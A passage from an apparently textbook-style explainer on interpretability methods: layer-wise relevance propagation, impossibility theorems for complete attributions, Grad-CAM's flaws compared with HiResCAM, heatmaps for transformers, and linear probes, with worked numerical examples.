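In the two-pixel network the cat logit is 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + 3*h*₃ = 4 − 1 + 0 = 3, so the relevance of the three hidden units, ignoring *ε*, is 4, −1 and 0. The next step back divides each unit's relevance among the terms in the sum entering it. The sum entering *h*₁ is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Its terms come from the first pixel, the second pixel and the bias, which therefore get 2/2, 1/2 and −1/2 of *h*₁'s relevance. The sum entering *h*₂ is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1.

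| Unit | Its relevance | To the first pixel | To the second pixel | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| *h*₂ | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 1 | −4 |

The total relevance at every layer is 3, counting the biases' share. This property is called conservation, and it resembles completeness. But the pixels' relevance alone adds up to 7, because the biases' share is −4.

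The pixel scores, 6 and 1, are the same as those from gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that the two methods' scores always match in networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, if the biases take part in the division and *ε* is negligible. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that, in general, LRP works like gradient times input, except that it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. This ratio equals the slope for a ReLU but can be very different for an S-shaped function such as tanh. At an input of 5, tanh has a slope of about 0.0002 but a ratio of about 0.2, so relevance still gets through where the gradient almost vanishes.

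So basic LRP can cope with saturation in some networks but not in others. In the ReLU network for min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), the output at (1, 1) comes entirely from the last bias. That bias absorbs all the relevance, so both inputs get zero.

Leaving the biases out of the division ensures that the inputs receive the whole output, but it violates implementation invariance, because LRP can then give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such networks, ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂)), which both output 1 at (3, 1). If LRP leaves out the biases, it gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. If it includes them, it gives 3 and −1 in both, but these add up to 2 instead of 1.

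Other versions of LRP change how units divide their relevance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a family of rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. One of them passes relevance only to inputs that contribute positively, which gives the two pixels attributions of 2 and 1. The attributions below are all for the same cat logit of 3.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
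|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 2 | 1 | 3 |

### LRP in transformers

The basic rule does not cover the attention and normalisation operations in transformers. In an attention module, each position scores the other positions, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the module adds up lists of numbers called values, each multiplied by its weight. Normalisation layers rescale each hidden state by its own spread. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified these operations as the main reasons why gradients are unreliable in transformers. Its version of LRP treats the attention weights and the spread as constants, so both operations become weighted sums. All the relevance in attention then flows through the values,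 so the result does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights too. If a weight of 0.4 multiplies a value of 5 and the product has a relevance of 2, the weight and the value get 1 each. They use gradient times input for the softmax. With scores of 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 0.27 and the other 0.73 is lost. They justify this loss by noting that a softmax gives nonzero weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output works like a bias. They pass relevance through normalisation unchanged.

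The procedure is easy to run as a modified form of gradient times input. Arras and colleagues show that a program can leave the forward pass unchanged and alter only the gradients at certain steps, for example by halving them at each multiplication. This made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

They also tested several methods on sentences in which a language model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two forms' logits, and treated the verb's grammatical subject as the right answer. The table gives the proportion of sentences in which at least one of the two top-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

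| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP did best on Llama but not on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Gradient times input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small. The test used only sentences that the models got right, and it assumes that they did so by using the subject, though a model could also have used another noun.

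Tests on the model itself can rank attribution methods differently from agreement with the expected answer. Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on questions about short passages. They removed words in order of their scores and measured the effect on the output. They also measured how well the highlighted words overlapped with the correct answer. Integrated gradients did better than gradient times input on the removal test (0.77 to 0.27) but worse on overlap (0.16 to 0.39).

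Conservation also depends on which parts of the model the rules cover. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP violate conservation by ignoring positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order. *RelP* (2025) applies LRP's rules to hidden components of language models in a technique called relevance patching, which a later section covers.

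### What completeness does not guarantee

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. Wang and colleagues point out that an image with *d* input numbers has *d* unknown attributions but only one equation relating them.

A more serious problem arises when someone uses attributions to predict the effect of changing a feature. In the two-pixel network, the second pixel has no effect on the gap between the cat and dog logits near this image. Yet integrated gradients for that gap, from a black baseline, gives the second pixel −0.67. That score comes from the first third of the path, where the images are much darker, *h*₁ is off, and brightening the second pixel narrows the gap.

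Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within some range of its current value. For example, would raising a loan applicant's credit score raise or lower the predicted risk of default? The user sees only the attributions. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes both integrated gradients and SHAP. (Their linearity is a condition on outputs that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then get what it would get if its own function were the whole model.)

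The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary throughout the range of interest and beyond it, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour the user is asking about, the class contains models that behave that way within the range and follow a simple piecewise linear function outside it.

Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them these methods recover the right answer.

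Single-feature models are enough to show the construction. Suppose the feature's value is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values between 0.8 and 1.2. Each of the following functions needs only one or two ReLUs.

| Model | Up to 0.8 | From 0.8 | Effect of raising the feature from 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* | *x* | Output rises | 1 |
| B | 1.5*x* | 2 − *x* | Output falls | 1 |
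| C | 1.25*x* | 1 | No effect | 1 |
| D | 1 − 0.25*x* | *x* | Output rises | 0 |

With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at *f*(1) − *f*(0). Models A and B behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same attribution, and models A and D behave identically there but get different ones. One can combine any local behaviour with any attribution by bending the function outside the range. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

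Suppose the user chooses between "rises" and "falls" by any rule based on the attribution, possibly with some randomness. The attribution is the same for A and B, so the rule answers "falls" with the same probability, *p*, for both. It is then right about A with probability 1 − *p* and about B with probability *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the model and tossed a coin.

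The same argument applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria did not affect patients' survival. Model D shows why this inference can be wrong.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete and does not depend on a baseline. At *x* = 1 the gradients of the four models are 1, −1, 0 and 1, which correctly describe how each output changes near that point. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can perfectly determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still can't do better than guessing. The gradient loses this advantage for larger changes.

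### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether these methods fail on networks trained in the usual way, which the theorem does not show. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each dataset, using different random seeds, and explained 20 test examples for each network.

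One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and the other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the right answers by running each network on 20 copies of the example, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, each feature was one pixel, and they sampled ten pixels per image.

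SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Using each feature's minimum value as the baseline generally worked better than using its average, but both baselines were often near chance. On tabular data, methods that use only the model's behavior near the input (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks for tabular data may be simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide.

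Gradients and integrated gradients both failed on images, so the result does not favour gradients over integrated gradients. The result also concerns single pixels, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region. The integral used only 20 steps, the bottom of the range the method's inventors recommend, so some of the error may come from the approximation.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns the worst case, because it requires a rule to work for every model in a rich class. Training may produce only a small, well-behaved part of that class, and if somebody could describe that part, the theorem might no longer apply. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly with experiments and partly with a result about averages. They take the functions *ax*ⁿ − *x*, draw *a* at random from a bell curve, and use a suitable baseline. The sign of any complete and linear attribution then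 differs from the sign of the slope at *x* = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. These functions are too simple for the main theorem to cover, so the problem doesn't depend on contrived functions. The result doesn't show much about how often the problem occurs in real networks.

The theorem also doesn't stop integrated gradients from serving its original purpose. For both A and B, the attribution of 1 correctly equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It is a mistake to treat this as a prediction about small changes to the input. A user who wants to know about those could use a baseline close to the input. With a baseline of 0.9, the attribution is 0.1 for model A and −0.1 for model B. But this is equivalent to running the model at 0.9 and comparing the outputs.

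As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. The user first defines the task precisely, including which features may change, by how much, and how large an effect counts, then runs the model on many inputs within that range. For example, to check whether a single feature matters, the user can give it random values and see whether the output changes. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, each extra run reduces the chance of missing a real effect by at least a fixed proportion.

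When features can act together, the number of runs needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. In one example, ten pixels hold a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred runs for all the pixels of an image, but it has no such guarantee.

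### Correlated features and retraining

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only one trained network. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining with a different random seed can change which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, no single ranking can place one feature above the other and be faithful to both models.

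The proof is sound and short: a fixed ranking that puts income first is wrong about the second model, and one that puts the debt ratio first is wrong about the first. The paper calls a ranking "complete" if it orders every pair of features, which has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output. (It also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect, since integrated gradients has both.)

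How much this matters depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues, who mainly tested SHAP on tree-based models, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions over many retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. The average describes what models of that kind tend to learn from the data, so it can't explain a particular deployed model's decision.

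## How Grad-CAM makes heatmaps, and where they mislead

Saliency maps and integrated gradients trace the output back to individual pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) stops at a late layer of an image classifier and scores regions instead. Its heatmaps are smooth and usually fall on a recognisable object. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, works on almost any convolutional network, but it can highlight regions that have no effect on the output.

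### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks that use global average pooling, which averages each feature map from the last convolutional layer into a single number. These networks then compute each class logit as a weighted sum of the averages, with one weight per feature map.

The order of averaging and weighting doesn't matter, so the same logit can be written in two ways (leaving out the bias):

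*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ [(1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵏᵢⱼ] = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ]

Here *A*ᵏᵢⱼ is the activation in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, *w*ₖ is the map's weight for the class, and *Z* is the number of cells in a map. The last bracket gives one number for each cell, and these numbers form the class activation map. Their average is the logit, so each cell's score reflects its actual contribution to the logit.

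Many classifiers of the time ended in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of three well-known networks with global average pooling and retrained them on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

They then drew a box around the largest region where the heatmap exceeded 20% of its maximum. In the ImageNet localization contest, their best network had an error rate of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A more elaborate way of choosing boxes lowered the error rate to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained on labelled object locations.

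### Grad-CAM step by step

CAM's main drawback is that anyone who wants to explain a network with a different ending has to rebuild it, and then gets an explanation of the rebuilt network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by taking the weights from gradients:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class and run a backward pass from its logit *y*, stopping at those feature maps. This gives a gradient for every cell of every map.
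3. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight for the map: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Apply a ReLU to each cell: *L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ).
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and display it as a heatmap.

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is *w*ₖ/*Z* in every cell of map *k*, so averaging over the cells also gives *w*ₖ/*Z*. Grad-CAM's heatmap is therefore the CAM heatmap multiplied by a constant, except that the ReLU sets negative scores to zero.

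Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Units in late layers tend to respond to meaningful patterns such as parts of objects, while the fully connected layers that follow lose the layout of the image. They added the ReLU to keep only regions that count in favour of the class. Without it, the heatmaps sometimes covered other objects too.

The heatmap is class-specific because the weights change with the class, although the feature maps don't. A map that responds to wheels can have a large positive weight for "car" and a negative one for "cat". The chosen output can also be a word in a caption or the answer to a question. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network the colour of a fire hydrant in a picture. The heatmap for the answer "red" fell on the hydrant's red lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" fell on its yellow cap.

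Grad-CAM heatmaps are also coarse. The last feature maps of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier common in these experiments, have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 256 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Enlarging the heatmap in step 6 makes it look smooth but adds no information.

### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localization task. The table gives error rates for networks based on VGG-16. A bounding box counts as correct only if the predicted class is also correct.

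| Method | Box error, top guess | Box error, five guesses | Classification error, top guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| CAM, retrained network | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% |

Grad-CAM did about as well as CAM without changing the network. The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images, measuring how much the network's score changed, and comparing the changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was weak for both methods, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM.

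Two other experiments tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by a sharper pixel-level map from guided backpropagation. Both used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 43 workers saw visualizations of images containing two kinds of object and said which kind each visualization showed. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone.

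In the second experiment, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers meant VGG-16 seemed more reliable, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers favoured the better network with both methods, and Guided Grad-CAM improved the rating only modestly. Neither experiment tested the plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

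### The averaged-weight flaw

Step 3 replaces all of a map's gradients with their average. This is harmless when the later layers treat every cell alike, as global average pooling does, but in other networks the output can depend on only one part of a feature map.

Suppose a network has one feature map with four cells, holding 2, 0, 0 and 3. In the first version, the output is the sum of the cells. In the second, it is 4 times the first cell, so the other three have no effect. The last row shows HiResCAM, which multiplies the gradient and the activation cell by cell instead of averaging the gradient over the feature map. Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

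| | Output is the sum of the cells | Output is 4 times the first cell |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 8 |
| Gradients | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Averaged weight | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 0, 3 |
| HiResCAM | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |

Grad-CAM gives the two networks the same heatmap. For the second network, it scores the last cell highest, at 3, although changing that cell's value would not affect the output. HiResCAM gives a score only to the first cell, and that score, 8, equals the network's whole output.

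Averaging the gradients can also erase evidence. If the output were 4 times the first cell minus 4 times the last, the gradients would be 4, 0, 0 and −4. Their average is zero, so Grad-CAM would produce a blank heatmap even though the output is −4. HiResCAM would give those two cells values of 8 and −12 before the ReLU.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the logit is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a bias. The gradients are the weights, so HiResCAM's scores are the terms of the weighted sum. With more layers after the last convolutional layer, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee. HiResCAM still multiplies gradient by activation, and like gradient times input, it can miss contributions when later layers saturate.

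Many popular networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, end in global average pooling, so the two methods agree at the last convolutional layer of these networks. The flaw therefore matters mainly for networks with fully connected layers, such as VGG, and for heatmaps from earlier layers, where gradients generally vary from cell to cell. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of a ResNet and a DenseNet without global average pooling.

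### A network blocked from part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved a theorem about a small untrained network before testing whether the flaw appears in one of realistic size. The small network has a convolutional layer, a pooling layer that keeps the largest activation in each block of cells, and a single layer of weights leading to the logit. The weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so the lower half of the image has essentially no effect on the output. The remaining weights and the filters are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

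If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell is at least

[(*V* − 20)/√*V*] × √(*h*′*w*′/16π) × (τ²/*hw*) × ‖*m*‖

where *V* is the number of filters, *h* × *w* is the size of a feature map, *h*′ × *w*′ is its size after pooling, τ is the standard deviation of the random numbers, and ‖*m*‖ measures the brightness of the patch of image that the cell depends on. The formula is the same for both halves of the image. On average, then, Grad-CAM highlights any patch that isn't completely black, whether or not it can affect the output.

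This result is weaker than it may sound because, in any one random network, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU makes the expected score positive by turning the negative sums into zeros. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after training.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer. Each cell in the remaining five rows depends on a wide area of pixels, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no effect on the output. The network's top guess was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network when those weights were not set to zero.

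They made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. A faithful heatmap should leave the second animal blank. STACK-MIX joins the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. STACK-GEN contains pictures from an image generator that was prompted for one animal stacked on top of another.

The table shows the share of each heatmap's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) that falls in the blocked strip. The strip covers 24% of the image, so an evenly spread heatmap would get about 49%, the square root of 24%. Every method here except HiResCAM gives each feature map a single weight, and these methods differ in how they compute that weight.

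| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active cells more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Score when the map serves as a mask over the image | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score when the map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
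| Opti-CAM | Search for weights whose combined mask keeps the score high | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps, ignoring the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM put less of its heatmap in the strip than an even spread would, but far more than the correct amount, zero. EigenCAM did worst, which makes sense because it ignores the layers after the feature maps, where the block is.

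Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so noisy or saturated gradients can't explain their errors. In the four-cell example, setting the whole map to zero lowers the output from 8 to 0. Ablation-CAM divides this drop by the original output, giving a weight of 1 and the same misleading heatmap as Grad-CAM. XGrad-CAM is designed to make the scores add up to the output. Its weight is (2 × 4 + 3 × 0)/5 = 1.6, so the first and last cells get 3.2 and 4.8. These add up to 8, but the last cell still gets the larger score even though it has no effect on the output.

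HiResCAM doesn't highlight the strip, because its gradients there are exactly zero, but it leaves out other pixels that can affect the output. The gradients are zero in all nine blocked rows of the feature maps, so the bottom 61% of the enlarged heatmap is always blank. Only the bottom 24% of the image has no effect, and the 37% above that can influence the output through cells higher up. Draelos and Carin's guarantee covers the cells of the feature map, but enlarging the grid wrongly treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. Grad-CAM enlarges its grid in the same way.

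The experiment proves that these heatmaps can highlight pixels with no influence on the network's output, even when the network classifies photographs reasonably well. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, where few cells are completely disconnected.

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on such methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, including two other variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM works cell by cell like HiResCAM but ignores negative gradients, which lets it collect detail from earlier layers. Finer-CAM explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. Because it uses the difference between the two scores, it also avoids Srinivas and Fleuret's logit-shift objection to Grad-CAM, which differentiates a single logit.

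### Rough localization

Many people use Grad-CAM only to find roughly where in an image the evidence for a class lies. For this purpose its coarseness is acceptable, and the averaging may even help. Draelos and Carin measured how well heatmaps covered the labelled objects in a standard set of photographs, dividing the area shared by heatmap and object by the total area covered by either. Grad-CAM scored 31.8% to HiResCAM's 29.1% on their ResNet, and 29.4% to 28.9% on their DenseNet. Mechanical Turk workers who saw 250 pairs of heatmaps also judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes.

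Draelos and Carin do not accept a heatmap's overlap with the object as evidence of faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tracks, but it would score badly for missing the train. A heatmap that covered the whole train would score better but hide the network's reliance on the tracks.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case in which a rough location was enough to help diagnose a network's errors. They trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on pictures from the same search but was only 82% accurate on a more balanced set. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair, which suggested that the network was using gender as a cue. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training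 pictures by gender, accuracy rose to 90%. The picture counts and the retraining supported the explanation without relying on the heatmaps.

Another way to check a heatmap is to delete the pixels it highlights. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports this test on a network that classifies hand signs. Over 200 images, the average probability of the predicted class during deletion was 0.081 when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first and 0.211 when pixels were deleted in random order. The paper concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region as evidence. But any heatmap that highlighted the hand would probably beat random deletion, so the test supports the heatmap's rough location more than its details.

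Even a well-placed heatmap doesn't show how strong the evidence for a class is. Selvaraju and colleagues made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog and a cat, which led VGG-16 to give "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" (the dog's breed) about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM heatmap for "boxer" still fell on the dog. They present this as robustness, which is fair for locating the dog. But the usual display rescales every heatmap to a maximum of 1, so a class with a near-zero probability can look as well supported as the network's top prediction.

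### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, which is a list of numbers. Most versions add a classification token, which gathers information from the patches and alone determines the class scores. Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so anyone applying Grad-CAM has to choose a substitute. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a common choice is to treat the patch tokens as the cells of a feature map. In ViT-B/16, a standard model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patch tokens, which form a 14 × 14 grid. The numbers at the same position in every patch token then serve as one feature map.

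*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the other choices. The "feature maps" can come from several places in any layer, including the hidden states, the attention weights and the output of the small network that follows attention. The weights for these maps can come from the gradients at the patch tokens or at the classification token. Together these options give well over 100 plausible heatmaps for one image and one class.

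Of the many Grad-CAM heatmaps computed for a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B/16 classified correctly, some highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of a correct heatmap. Middle layers often gave more convincing heatmaps than the last layer. Averaging the gradients of the patch tokens at the end of the last layer can give a nearly blank heatmap, because by then only the classification token affects the output.

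The grid also shows location less reliably than in a convolutional network. Attention mixes information between distant patches at every layer, so a token put back in its original place may still carry information from elsewhere in the image.

Wall and colleagues then checked how researchers report their choices. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, 101 (58%) cited only methods for convolutional networks. Only 26 (15%) justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on one that earlier work had justified, and these 26 used 13 different adaptations. Most papers used the heatmaps only as illustrations, but 23 made them part of a larger system, for example to guide image segmentation. The sample covers only certain open-access venues. Unless a paper reports the layer, the features and the source of the gradients, readers can't reproduce its heatmaps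 or rule out that someone picked the best-looking ones from many.

### Language models

Models that take both images and text can have a separate heatmap for each word they produce. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark of such models on surgical images, differentiates the logit of one output token with respect to the image features in the last layer of the language model. It cautions that the heatmap may indicate where the model focuses while generating a word but doesn't fully capture the model's reasoning. Wall and colleagues found that heatmaps for an image-and-text model varied substantially with both the word and the layer.

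*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, a relative of Grad-CAM for models that handle only text. At each layer, Grad-ELLM computes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to each number in the attention module's output, a weighted sum of the tokens' values. For each token, it multiplies these gradients by the token's share of that sum, adds up the results and applies a ReLU.

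Attention adds the tokens together, so one gradient for each number in the sum is correct for every token, just as one weight per map is correct under global average pooling. This step therefore avoids the averaged-weight flaw. But Huang and Chan replace the attention weights with a gentler scale, from 0 for the lowest similarity score to 1 for the highest, to avoid concentrating the scores on a few tokens. If three tokens have similarity scores of 10, 5 and 0, their softmax weights are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, while the gentler scale gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The second token can then get substantial credit even though its attention weight in the model was less than 1%.

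The Grad-ELLM paper tested its method, seven other attribution methods and random scores on 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. One measure removes high-scoring words and records how much the model's output changes. The other keeps those words and records how well the output is preserved. Both fix the expected number of words removed or kept, so giving every word a high score doesn't improve a method's result.

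Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models in the test that removes words. It scored 0.919 on one model, against 0.887 for the runner-up, and 0.520 on the other, against 0.517. The larger lead comes entirely from one of the five datasets, a set of yes/no questions. In the test that keeps words, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of the nine methods on both models. In the detailed results for one sentiment dataset, the methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the methods misrank the most important words or the model needs more context than a few words can provide.

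## What a probe can read from a hidden layer

A probe predicts some property of the input from a hidden layer's activations. It measures what information the layer contains, whether or not the output depends on that information, while a heatmap marks the parts of an input that matter to the output.

### Training a linear probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a property and label a set of inputs with it.
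2. Freeze the network's weights, run it on every input, and save the activations of one layer.
3. Use part of the data to fit a linear model that predicts the labels from the activations.
4. Measure how well it predicts the labels of the remaining data.
5. Repeat for the other layers.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the linear model as

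logits = *Wh* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* is a table of fitted weights and *b* is a list of biases. There is one logit for each possible label. If the property is a number, such as a position, the probe has a single output, which is its prediction. The usual score is then *R*², the share of the property's variation that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

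In the two-pixel network, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ on, the probe for the second pixel's brightness has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and a bias of −0.5.

Zhang and McCoy trained probes on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations and five possible verbs. Separate probes recovered the subject, the verb and the object with high accuracy from a language model's hidden state at the final full stop. Guessing an occupation at random would succeed about 1% of the time.

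The split in step 4 needs some care. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models many questions about each of 2,400 computer-generated images and also made noisy copies of them. They kept all versions of an image on the same side of the split so that a probe couldn't score well by recognising an image from its training data.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to monitor a network. They trained a probe at every layer to predict the same classes as the network. In two well-known image classifiers, the classes became steadily easier to separate at each successive layer. A layer that broke this pattern could indicate a design fault.

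Language researchers then probed layers for other properties. Barez and colleagues describe studies, mostly between 2016 and 2019, that tested for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. A network trained to predict words never has to output any of these, so a successful probe for them is harder to interpret than a successful probe for the network's own task.

### Content the output does not need

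Fedzechkina and colleagues show that a layer can hold much more information than its task requires. They gave three vision-language models an image and a question such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?", and told them to reply in one word. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the sphere's size and material, and the colours and number of the other objects, with near-perfect accuracy, though the sphere's position was harder to recover. A faithful saliency map for the answer "yes" might not highlight most of those other objects.

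A probe needs many labelled examples, whereas a saliency map needs only one image and one output. The probe's score describes the whole set of examples, not a particular prediction. The researcher must also decide beforehand which property to look for. In the doctor-and-nurse classifier, heatmaps that highlighted faces and hair led researchers to suspect that the network was using gender. A probe could have confirmed that a layer contained information about gender, but only after somebody had thought to label the images by gender.

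Fedzechkina and colleagues also trained probes on the model's final logits. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly held information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the image contained. With more of the top logits, the probes could also recover the size and material of the object being asked about, even when the question mentioned neither. Someone with enough of the logits could therefore learn some of what the hidden layers contain without access to the layers themselves.

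### The choice of label

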